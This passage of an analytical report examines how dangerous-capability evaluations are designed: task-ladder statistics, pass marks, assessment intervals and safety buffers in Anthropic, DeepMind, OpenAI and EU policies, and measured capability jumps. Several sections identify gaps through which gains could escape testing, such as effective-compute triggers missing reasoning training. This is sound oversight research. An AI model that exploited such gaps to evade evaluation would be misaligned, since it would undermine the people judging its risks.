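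Running the same tasks more often is a weak substitute for adding new ones. METR typically runs each task eight times per model. If each run passed or failed independently, with the success rate given by METR's type of curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Eight runs on each of 40 tasks therefore provide far less information than single runs on 320 separate tasks would.

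### How far apart the tiers can be

The calculations so far changed the range of the tasks as well as the number of tiers, so they don't isolate the effect of spacing. When the range is fixed, putting the 40 tasks in four tiers two doublings apart is about as precise as putting them in eight tiers one doubling apart. Both designs have five tasks per doubling. On the shallow curve, the standard error is about 0.86 doublings for both. On the steep curve, it is 0.32 with eight tiers and between 0.30 and 0.34 with four, depending on whether the model's horizon is at a tier or between two.

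With a logistic curve, when the tiers extend well above and below the model's ability, the standard error in doublings is approximately 1/√(ρs), where ρ is the number of tasks per doubling and s is the slope. The distance between tiers does not appear in the formula. A standard error of half a doubling needs about two tasks per doubling at a slope of 2 and about ten at a slope of 0.4, however evaluators group them into tiers.

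The approximation fails when the gaps get too wide. With two tiers of 20 tasks, four doublings apart, the error on the steep curve is 0.22 doublings for a model at one of the tiers but 0.59 for a model halfway between them. On the shallow curve, the error barely changes with the model's position, because four doublings span only 1.6 logits.

Thin tiers are harder to interpret individually, though. On the shallow curve, a model has a 55% chance of passing a task half a doubling below its horizon and a 45% chance of passing one half a doubling above it. With five tasks in each tier, it passes more tasks in the harder tier than in the easier one 26% of the time, compared with only 3% on the steep curve. A commenter on the Claude Opus 4.5 results noted a similar reversal, in which the model passed about a quarter of the 2- to 4-hour tasks but about half of the 4- to 16-hour tasks. Chance may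 not fully explain this, since another commenter observed that the shorter group consisted mostly of cybersecurity tasks.

*Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds* (Linacre, 1997) recommends that neighbouring thresholds on a rating scale be at least 1.4 and less than 5 logits apart. A threshold here is the ability at which a candidate is equally likely to receive either of two neighbouring marks, for example on an essay marked 0, 1 or 2. Because the advice concerns marks for a single essay or similar item, it does not apply directly to the gaps between capability tiers.

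The lower limit doesn't apply to separate tasks. Linacre sets it there because a rated item with gaps of at least 1.4 logits is equivalent to a series of independent yes-or-no questions. If two independent questions of identical difficulty are scored together as 0, 1 or 2, a score of 1 can come about in two ways, which puts the thresholds ln 2 below and ln 2 above the shared difficulty, or 1.39 logits apart. So 1.4 logits is the gap between thresholds that two equally hard questions produce, and it isn't a reason to avoid placing separate tasks closer together. The minimum also shrinks as the number of categories grows, and for five categories Linacre's formula gives gaps of 0.8 to 1.0. On the shallow curve, a 1.4-logit minimum would put tiers about 3.5 doublings apart, which is wider than the whole buffer in the earlier example.

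The limit matters more for a single long task with several checkpoints, which Gekker and colleagues recommend. The checkpoints in such a task are categories of one item. If their thresholds are closer together than Linacre's minimum, evaluators shouldn't count passing each one as an independent success.

Linacre's upper limit transfers better because it is based on how much information an item gives. He writes that when categories are too wide, a "dead zone" appears in the middle where the item gives less information. The same happens between tiers of tasks. With equal-sized tiers 5 logits apart, the standard error is 36% larger midway between two tiers than at a tier. With tiers 7 logits apart, it is 2.1 times as large. Five logits is about 12 doublings on the shallow curve and 2.5 on the steep one. Linacre says his guidelines won't always apply, and precision falls gradually as spacing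 increases, with no sudden drop at 5 logits.

### Turning a curve into a level

Policies usually need a single level, such as "below the warning level", and getting one from a curve of success rates requires a pass mark. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how to do this. Evaluators run several tasks at each difficulty level, repeat them, and plot the success rate against difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate fixed in advance, for example 10%. Irregular compares such levels with the combinations of abilities that each threat would require. A model that meets any one combination poses the risk.

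The pass mark can change the level a lot. The table applies three pass marks to a model with Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon, using the slope from its results and, for comparison, a slope of 2. The standard errors are rough and assume that evaluators estimate both the slope and the horizon from the 40 tasks on eight tiers.

| Pass mark | Level, slope 0.41 | Standard error (doublings) | Level, slope 2 | Standard error (doublings) |
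|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 minutes | 1.6 | 3 hours | 0.4 |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.9 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.3 |
| 10% | about 206 hours | 2.4 | 10.3 hours | 0.5 |

In the earlier example, the warning level is at 4-hour tasks and the danger threshold is at 32-hour tasks. On the shallow curve, this model is below the warning level at an 80% pass mark, just inside the buffer at 50% and past the danger threshold at 10%. It has about a one in four chance of completing a 32-hour task on that curve. A threshold stated as "32-hour tasks" therefore needs a success rate. The 206-hour figure is an extrapolation, since METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

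The choice of success rate depends on the threat. Gekker and colleagues use 10% in an example about code that spreads through a network and causes damage, and say that whether a 5% rate is dangerous depends on the threat model. A low rate makes sense where an attacker can easily try many times, and a higher one where a single failure would expose the attack.

Levels far from 50% are harder to measure because the effect of any error in the slope grows with distance from the horizon. Forty tasks at a single difficulty give no information about the slope, so evaluators can't use them to estimate an 80% or a 10% level without outside evidence. This is another reason to spread tasks out. Evaluators can also borrow a slope from other models. METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this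 on nearly all of their measures. But if a new model has a different slope, the borrowed one would put its 10% level in the wrong place.

Rules simpler than Irregular's can badly overestimate a model's horizon when the curve is shallow. Suppose evaluators count a tier as passed when the model succeeds on at least three of its five tasks, and report the highest tier passed. On the eight-tier ladder with a slope of 0.41, the model has a 37% chance of passing at least one tier that is 1.5 doublings or more above its horizon, compared with about 0.1% with a slope of 2. Fitting a curve through all the tiers makes the estimate much less sensitive to one lucky result. The estimate then depends on the curve's assumed form, although that may matter less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a comparison on mathematical programming puzzles, found that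 a quite different curve ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of a similar size.

A stated success rate is still ambiguous, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss distinguishes an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from an 80% average success rate over randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second definition gives a lower level, since unusually hard tasks pull the average down more than easy ones raise it. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, he estimated the 80% level at about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, a gap of nearly four and a half doublings. METR's figure was 42 minutes, from a newer set of tasks than the one behind the 27-minute estimate. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the average over random tasks, but a statistician who works with METR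 used that same definition and obtained 80% levels about twice as high as METR's.

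## The assessment intervals and safety buffers written into policies

A developer who wants a guaranteed warning has to decide how much a model's capabilities may grow between assessments and how far below the danger threshold the warning should come. Few developers have set numerical values for either. Anthropic published the most complete set in 2023 and withdrew it in two stages, in 2024 and 2026.

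### Anthropic's first numbers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) groups safeguards into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs). Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 required much stronger protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic committed to pause training if a model was about to need ASL-3 protections before they were ready.

Anthropic's policy gives three reasons why a developer might train past a threshold by accident. Models come in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and serious tests are slow because they will probably need fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every 4x rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed to set a safety buffer of 6x so that the tests would trigger early.

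The only justification for the 6x buffer is that it is larger than the 4x assessment interval, so that training can continue while the tests run. A 6x buffer does guarantee one assessment inside the buffer, because a model just under the warning level at one assessment is at most 4x further on at the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger threshold. Guaranteeing two assessments would have required a 16x buffer.

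The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover the time the tests take. Suppose a new model trains at a constant rate and reaches 4x the effective compute of the last tested model after 60 days. It will reach 6x after 90 days, so evaluators have 30 days to finish. If it reaches 4x after 20 days, they have only 10, but the Frontier Model Forum estimates that closer tests take a couple of weeks or more.

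The 6x buffer also has to cover gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were equivalent to about a 3x increase in compute per year, or 1.3x in three months. Multiplied by a 4x rise in effective compute, that gives 5.3x. The buffer is just large enough to cover this, leaving about 14% for testing time and measurement error.

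The policy does not explain why the interval is 4x, or show that the tests trigger at one-sixth of the compute at which a model becomes dangerous. Its most concrete test measures whether a model can replicate itself and survive without human help. The tasks would take a human expert 2 to 8 hours, a model passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of ten tries, and the warning comes when it passes half the tasks. Anthropic describes the 50% mark as the conservative choice that creates the buffer, but gives no measurement linking it to a 6x difference in compute.

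The one-in-ten rule makes the warning earlier. If tries were independent, a model that succeeded on only 7% of them would pass about half the tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs tend to give the same result each time, so the effect is probably smaller.

The wording also creates a problem, because the main text defines the ASL-3 level of autonomy as the same 50% success rate that the appendix uses as a warning. Taken literally, this leaves no buffer between the warning level and the danger threshold. A more charitable reading is that the real danger is replication outside the laboratory, and that the tasks are only simpler precursors to it.

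Anthropic also planned for tests that triggered too early or too late. If a test triggered and closer analysis showed that the buffer was wider than 6x, the company could write harder tests, update the policy and continue. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down access to it, consider deleting it, and revise the policy, perhaps by testing more often. For higher safety levels, Anthropic suggested testing every 2x or widening the buffer.

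### Six months and no stated buffer

Anthropic replaced these rules in version 2.0, in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, requires a comprehensive assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to receive one. "Notably more capable" means either a rise of 4x or more in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer can also order an assessment at any time.

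Anthropic moved from three months to six because it found that the shorter schedule made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its latest tests had finished three days late, and says the delay let teams improve their elicitation. It also admits that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

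In the buffer condition, T − W ≥ kJ + e, a longer interval increases the jump J, while better elicitation reduces the error e. Whether the change made a miss less likely depends on which effect is larger, and Anthropic published no estimate of either. Its informal figure for improvements after pretraining is 3x per year, or 1.7x over six months. At that rate, the worst case between assessments rises from roughly 5.3x to 6.9x, which is more than the old buffer. To offset this increase, better elicitation would have to reduce the understatement of capability by a factor of about 1.3.

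By then Anthropic had also dropped the 6x figure. It concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needed. According to the log, the tests in one domain had never been explicitly designed to establish a 6x buffer, and the company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

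Anthropic required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on a fixed buffer. The argument had to include informal forecasts of how elicitation would improve and how the model would do on the same tasks at the next round. If staff could not make the case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which the 6x rule did not clearly do, but it gives outsiders no number to check.

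The new timetable was also looser than "every six months" suggests. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether a model had met either trigger, but the policy didn't state how often, and it would ideally finish the full assessment within about a month of the trigger. Two sets of results could therefore be seven months apart without breaching the policy.

A footnote in Anthropic's policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training of a model just below a threshold to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards are in place. Without a tighter limit, a model 2x below the threshold that trained for another 4x would end up 2x above it. However, the limit is optional, and setting it well requires the kind of estimate that Anthropic had just said it could not make with confidence.

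The policy also allows for a model to skip a safety level, since crossing a threshold normally means moving up one level of safeguards but in some cases can mean moving up two or more. While upgrading to ASL-3, Anthropic would run a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. This would detect a large jump only after it had happened, and the detailed ASL-4 safeguards did not yet exist. In version 2.1, Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it developed models at the current one, arguing that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. If the safeguards were not ready, the policy relied on interim measures and, failing those, on withdrawing the model or deleting its weights.

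### The 2-to-8-hour checkpoint

In Anthropic's first policy, a model that passed half of the tasks of 2 to 8 hours required ASL-3 safeguards. After deciding that the abilities it first worried about did not by themselves require ASL-3, Anthropic used these tasks from version 2.0 to define a *checkpoint*, which a model reaches when it can perform a wide range of software engineering tasks of that length without help.

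If a model had not reached the checkpoint, Anthropic considered both of its thresholds for automated AI research ruled out. By the time a model reached it, the company aimed to be at or near the ASL-3 security standard. It would also publish an update and begin testing for the thresholds themselves. The checkpoint is a warning level in this report's terms, and its range of 2 to 8 hours spans two doublings.

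The buffer above the checkpoint has no stated width. As of version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, the lower threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely at Anthropic. Nobody has converted that into hours, so the number of doublings between the checkpoint and the threshold is unknown. The checkpoint also consists of tasks with clear results, while the threshold covers a whole job.

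This became a practical problem as models improved. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 falls within the checkpoint's range. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower research threshold, but wrote that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Once a model passes the checkpoint, the checkpoint can no longer be used to show that the model is below the threshold, and the policy has no tier between the two that could be used instead.

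### What effective compute leaves out

Anthropic needed a time-based trigger as well as a compute-based one because of how it measures effective compute. The method starts with a series of models trained in the old way with increasing amounts of compute, which gives a curve of performance against compute. Evaluators then find the point on that curve that matches the new model's performance.

In 2023, Anthropic suggested tracking the error a model makes when predicting unseen text. It later planned to measure this error on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic defines a K-fold rise as the improvement that K times as much training compute would produce in a *pretrained* model.

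Reasoning training happens after pretraining. If a developer applies it to a pretrained model it has already assessed, effective compute stays at 1x, however much better the finished model becomes, because the pretrained model has not changed. A scaffold doesn't alter the model at all, so GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a specialised harness would also count as 1x, and neither change could set off a 4x trigger.

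The first policy defined effective compute as the compute a model would have needed without improvements to pretraining *or fine-tuning* techniques, which ought to include gains from reasoning training. But the policy measured it by prediction error on text, which would miss most of those gains. Version 2.2 has a similar mismatch. Its trigger refers to a model's performance on automated tests in risky domains, but the accompanying definition again refers to the pretrained model.

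Evaluators could instead compare finished models, but reasoning training may help a great deal with mathematics and very little with factual recall, so the equivalent compute would differ from task to task. Some tasks may have no equivalent amount, because no amount of compute with the old methods would have been enough. Anthropic describes effective compute as a fairly new concept that it might replace, and the search for a combined measure as ongoing research.

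Setting assessment intervals in calendar time avoids the measurement problem. Anthropic says it uses months because it has no metric that estimates the effect of these improvements more precisely. A fixed interval eventually leads to a test whatever caused the gain, even if nobody thought to measure that cause. But it treats all six-month periods alike. If the pace of improvement after pretraining doubled on a log scale, from 3x to 9x per year, six months would bring a 3x gain instead of 1.7x. Combined with a 4x rise in effective compute, the total gain between assessments would be 12x.

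Anthropic estimated that from about 2018 to 2024, training compute for leading models grew 4.2x per year, with further gains of 2.8x per year from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after pretraining, or about 35x per year combined. Only the first two count as effective compute, which therefore grew 11.8x per year. At that rate, effective compute takes nearly seven months to rise 4x, so on average the six-month trigger would have come first.

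Version 2.2 sets its higher threshold for automated research at double this pace, or about 1,000x per year. At that rate, all sources of progress together would be worth 32x in six months, compared with 6x at the historical average. An interval chosen for normal progress is therefore least suitable in the situation this threshold is meant to identify. The 4x trigger would prompt tests more often if most of the extra growth came from pretraining, but if it came from reasoning training, only the time limit or the officer's judgement would prompt a test.

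Another rule has the same weakness. If a model needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic cannot yet provide, the company will not train further models of comparable or greater capability, which it defines as at least 1x the first model's effective compute. A new model that is somewhat weaker after pretraining could pass this check, then become the more capable of the two through much better reasoning training.

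### Reports in place of test triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect in February 2026 and no longer includes the 4x or six-month triggers. Anthropic now promises a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the overall risk. The reports include capability test results, so testing continues, but the interval applies to publication.

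Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 2026, can require a separate analysis for a new model released between reports. The company publishes one when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the risks significantly exceed those already analysed. The policy gives no number for "significantly", and it mentions "effective compute" only in its list of past changes.

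Version 3.4 also lets a report describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. With reports six months apart, a model that Anthropic began using internally just after one cut-off date might not appear in a report for about seven months, unless the company judged its risks great enough for a separate analysis.

The policy's thresholds have also become coarser. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, point out that one threshold for automated research has replaced the previous two. It resembles the higher of the pair, and the 2-to-8-hour checkpoint has gone. They add that the policy now specifies safeguards only for the next capability level, where it previously covered two levels ahead. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding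 safeguards.

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Shortening the interval between assessments cannot solve this, because the most informative test takes longer than the interval.

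### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. This 6x is an interval between tests, whereas Anthropic's 6x was a buffer. Google DeepMind promised a buffer adequate for the gap between tests but did not say how wide it would be. By the buffer condition, it would have to be at least 6x, and wider to allow for fine-tuning gains and measurement error.

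The February 2025 revision gives neither figure. Google DeepMind sets an *alert threshold* for its early-warning tests, meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. It says it may test more often or move the threshold if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. However, the first sign of faster progress may come too late for either change to help.

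OpenAI set the shortest compute interval. The December 2023 draft of its *Preparedness Framework* called for tests whenever effective compute rose by more than 2x and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Over a hundredfold rise in effective compute, a 2x rule leads to six assessments, a 4x rule to three and a 6x rule to two.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision replaced the 2x rule with a list of events. It covers new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance capabilities even if only staff use them, and significant changes in how an existing model is deployed. It also covers smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. An event rule can cover a new scaffold that a compute rule would miss, but only if someone recognises the change as significant. The revision also cut the draft's four risk levels to two, High and Critical, which leaves fewer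 formal steps below the danger thresholds.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must define risk tiers for its most powerful models in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that tests failed to draw out a model's full ability. The code does not specify the number of tiers or the size of the margin.

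The code also asks developers to define points during a model's life at which they will run lighter tests. The bases it suggests for choosing these points include time, training compute, stages of development, and the compute and tools available to a model in use. Tracking the compute and tools in use directly addresses the gap in effective compute, because reasoning models often gain from more computation per answer and scaffolds supply tools. Developers must also send regulators an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed.

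| Policy | Trigger based on training growth | Trigger based on time or events | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | 4x effective compute | 3 months | 6x effective compute |
| OpenAI draft (2023) | 2x effective compute | Major algorithmic breakthrough | No number |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6x effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", no number |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | 4x effective compute | 6 months of fine-tuning and elicitation gains | No number; staff must argue that the model is far enough below |
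| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | No number | Regular tests, no fixed interval | Adjustable alert threshold, no number |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No number | Releases, new agents, major changes | No number |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Developer chooses | Developer chooses; updated report at least every 6 months for the most capable models | Safety margin, no number |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | No number | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis for significantly more capable models | No number |

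### Objections to the numbers and to their removal

The simplest objection to the 4x interval is that Anthropic never justified it. Justifying it would require measuring how far a model typically moves up a ladder of dangerous tasks when its effective compute rises 4x, and no version of the policy includes such a measurement. Anthropic always described the policy as provisional, and any first number would have been partly a guess. But the 4x interval stayed in the policy for sixteen months after Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer, even though the size of that buffer was the only reason the policy had given for thinking the interval safe.

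By a crude conversion, the original 6x buffer may have been only 0.9 to 1.5 time-horizon doublings wide, and the 4x interval 0.7 to 1.2. At Anthropic's estimate of 35x per year, a 6x gain takes about six months. Time horizons doubled roughly every seven months in the data behind Bova's simulation and every four months on METR's more recent chart. The conversion combines averages from different periods and assumes that a compute-equivalent gain is worth the same on every ladder, so it shows only the rough scale.

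On a shallow success curve, even forty ideal tasks needed an allowance of 1.4 doublings for measurement error, which is about the whole width of the buffer. Given these figures, Anthropic's view that it could not confidently establish a 6x buffer looks reasonable. It also seems that the buffer should have been wider, and that dropping the number did not remove the need for a buffer.

Another objection is that each revision made the policy harder for outsiders to enforce. Anyone could in principle check whether three months had passed or whether a model had succeeded on half the tasks. A judgement that a model is "sufficiently" far from a threshold or not "significantly" more capable is much harder to challenge. Defenders of the change can point out that Anthropic had called its five example tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change, and that tests tied to fixed tasks can become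 outdated or miss new risks. But a deadline does not depend on the quality of the tests, so those arguments don't explain why a trigger needs to be vague.

Williams and Freund are also concerned that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. A wide buffer makes this worse because it triggers while the model is still some way from danger, so staff can plausibly argue that the test was too cautious. The newer Risk Reports give Anthropic less reason to avoid admitting a risk. But the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

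The value of a buffer also depends on what the developer does with the time it provides. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the general commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the lead to developers with weaker protections. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Williams and Freund were initially negative about the change but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a commitment it would not keep, but they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

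## How far successive models have moved on graded tests

Anthropic's policies don't give the size of the jump, J. Evaluators can estimate it from the results of successive models on the same graded tests. AISI has kept such a record for cyber skills since 2023, and METR has kept one for the length of software tasks that models can complete.

### Four tiers of cyber skill

AISI's main cyber suite consists of "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks are tiered by the skill and experience a person would need to solve them. The tiers run from technical non-expert through apprentice (less than a year of experience) and practitioner to expert (typically more than ten years).

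AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. That is a rise of 2.3 logits, or about 0.6 logits every six months. Success rates rose at a similar pace on two of AISI's other suites. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, they went from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025, and on a set of self-replication tasks, from under 5% to over 60% between early 2023 and summer 2025. Both work out at 0.7 to 0.8 logits per six months. These are averages over long periods, so the largest single jump must have been bigger than these averages.

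Models improved much faster on the expert tier. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI gave models far more tokens on the upper two tiers than on the lower two, so results are harder to compare across tiers.

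Years of experience are easy to explain to a minister, but they measure how long people take to acquire a skill, not how much harder a model will find each tier than the last. A developer who set the warning level at the practitioner tier and the danger threshold at the expert tier couldn't tell from years of experience how many capability jumps separate the two.

Even the order of the tiers is doubtful. Models completed their first expert tasks in the same year that the best of them still failed half of the apprentice tasks. If the expert tier were uniformly 4 logits harder than the apprentice tier, a model at 50% on apprentice tasks would pass about 2% of expert tasks, so a few early successes are possible. But going from 2% to 73% on the expert tier in a year would mean a gain of about 5 logits, roughly four times the yearly gain on the apprentice tier. More likely, the tiers overlap,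 and some tasks that need a decade of human experience are fairly easy for a model.

The averages also hide losses on individual tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The buffer arithmetic assumed that capability never falls, which may be reasonable for a tier average but is a poor assumption for a warning level that depends on one or two tasks.

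The expert tier has no upper limit, so a model that passes three-quarters of it may be barely able to do those tasks or able to do much harder ones.

### The same tasks measured in human time

AISI also estimates how long each task would take a cyber expert, which shows how far apart tasks are in difficulty, as the tiers do not. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest. On this measure, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

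In February 2026, AISI refitted the trend from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, at an 80% success rate. The doubling time was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In a later analysis of models released over the previous year, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million.

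In AISI's figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. By mid-2026, AISI put the frontier at roughly 2 hours under the same token limit. That is 2.9 doublings in about nine months, compared with the 1.9 expected from a 4.7-month doubling time. The break therefore amounts to about one extra doubling, but this is approximate because the two horizons come from different fits.

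AISI could not measure the jump more precisely because the suite had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. AISI deliberately set a low token limit for these runs. Without it, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

### METR's time horizons, release by release

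METR's record uses the same units and covers more models. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). The table lists five strong models from that period and the days between their public releases. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 is METR's later estimate of about 12 hours.

| Step | Days | 50% time horizon | Jump (doublings) | Expected at one doubling per 89 days | Expected at one doubling per 4 months |
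|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 60 to 121 minutes | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 121 to 214 minutes | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 214 to 320 minutes | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 320 to about 720 minutes | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Over the whole period, horizons grew twelvefold in 346 days, or one doubling every 97 days, but the steps were uneven. Opus 4.6 had 2.25 times the horizon of its predecessor after 73 days, about twice the jump a four-month doubling time implies. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was smaller than either trend predicts.

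The estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 aren't directly comparable. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and the 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates that correction. If the full reduction applies, Opus 4.5's horizon was 256 minutes and the jump to Opus 4.6 was 1.5 doublings. METR also measured other models released between these five, such as GPT-5.2, so the frontier may have risen in smaller steps.

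Developers test their own models, and the steps between one company's releases can be even more uneven. On METR's older task set, Anthropic's successive releases after Claude Opus 4 gained 0.4 doublings (Opus 4.1), 0.1 (Sonnet 4.5) and 1.2 (Opus 4.5, released 56 days after Sonnet 4.5). The steps vary partly because Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models. An evaluator who had set J from the first two steps would have underestimated the third by a factor of at least three.

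The choice of tasks affects the size of a jump as much as the choice of models does. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was 1.1 doublings on METR's older task set and 0.6 on the newer one. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Anyone who replaces part of a ladder between two assessments therefore needs to run the older model on the new tasks too, or the change in tasks will look like a change in capability.

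The uncertainty in each estimate is also larger than the jumps between successive models. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the newer task set runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings. But much of that uncertainty comes from which tasks METR included. Two models tested on the same tasks share that part of the uncertainty, so the difference between them is probably known more precisely than either model's estimate.

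### From doubling times to distances

If horizons double every d months, the expected jump over t months is t/d doublings, or a factor of 2^(t/d). The table applies this formula to the published doubling times.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Expected jump in 6 months (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 1.3x | 1.7x | 0.75 |
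| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 1.4x | 1.9x | 0.9 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024 | 1.6x | 2.4x | 1.3 |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 1.6x | 2.6x | 1.4 |
| 4 months | METR's original chart, as Newsroom America reports it | 1.7x | 2.8x | 1.5 |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 2.0x | 4.1x | 2.1 |

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 has held up with later models. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's data, gives 129 days using results up to April 2026. The estimate since 2024 is based on a shorter period and is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gave a different value, 109 days.

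These rates determine how far apart tiers must be for models to climb exactly one every six months. Starting from 4-hour tasks, the next two tiers would be at about 11 and 32 hours with a four-month doubling time, or about 17 and 68 hours with an 89-day doubling time. If tiers are closer together than this, models will often pass two or more in six months.

The trend gives only the average jump, though, and a buffer has to cover the largest. Suppose an evaluator tested the best public model on 6 August 2025, the day before GPT-5 came out, and again on 5 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Three large releases fell within those six months. Measured from o3, the horizon rose by 2.6 doublings, almost sixfold. On METR's older set, Claude Opus 4.1, released the day before the first test, was 0.3 doublings above o3, so 2.3 may be fairer. Both figures are above the 2.1 doublings that the fastest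 trend gives for six months, and well above the 1.5 given by the trend of one doubling every four months.

For developers who want two assessments inside the buffer, the earlier condition requires twice the largest jump, which here would be about five doublings. The same record suggests that a smaller buffer could be enough, because a large jump in one interval tends to average out over two. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, nearly a year, the total gain was 3.6 doublings. For k assessments, the buffer needs to cover the largest gain over k consecutive intervals, which may be well below kJ. Four steps are little data for estimating that gain, so an evaluator relying on the estimate should leave some margin.

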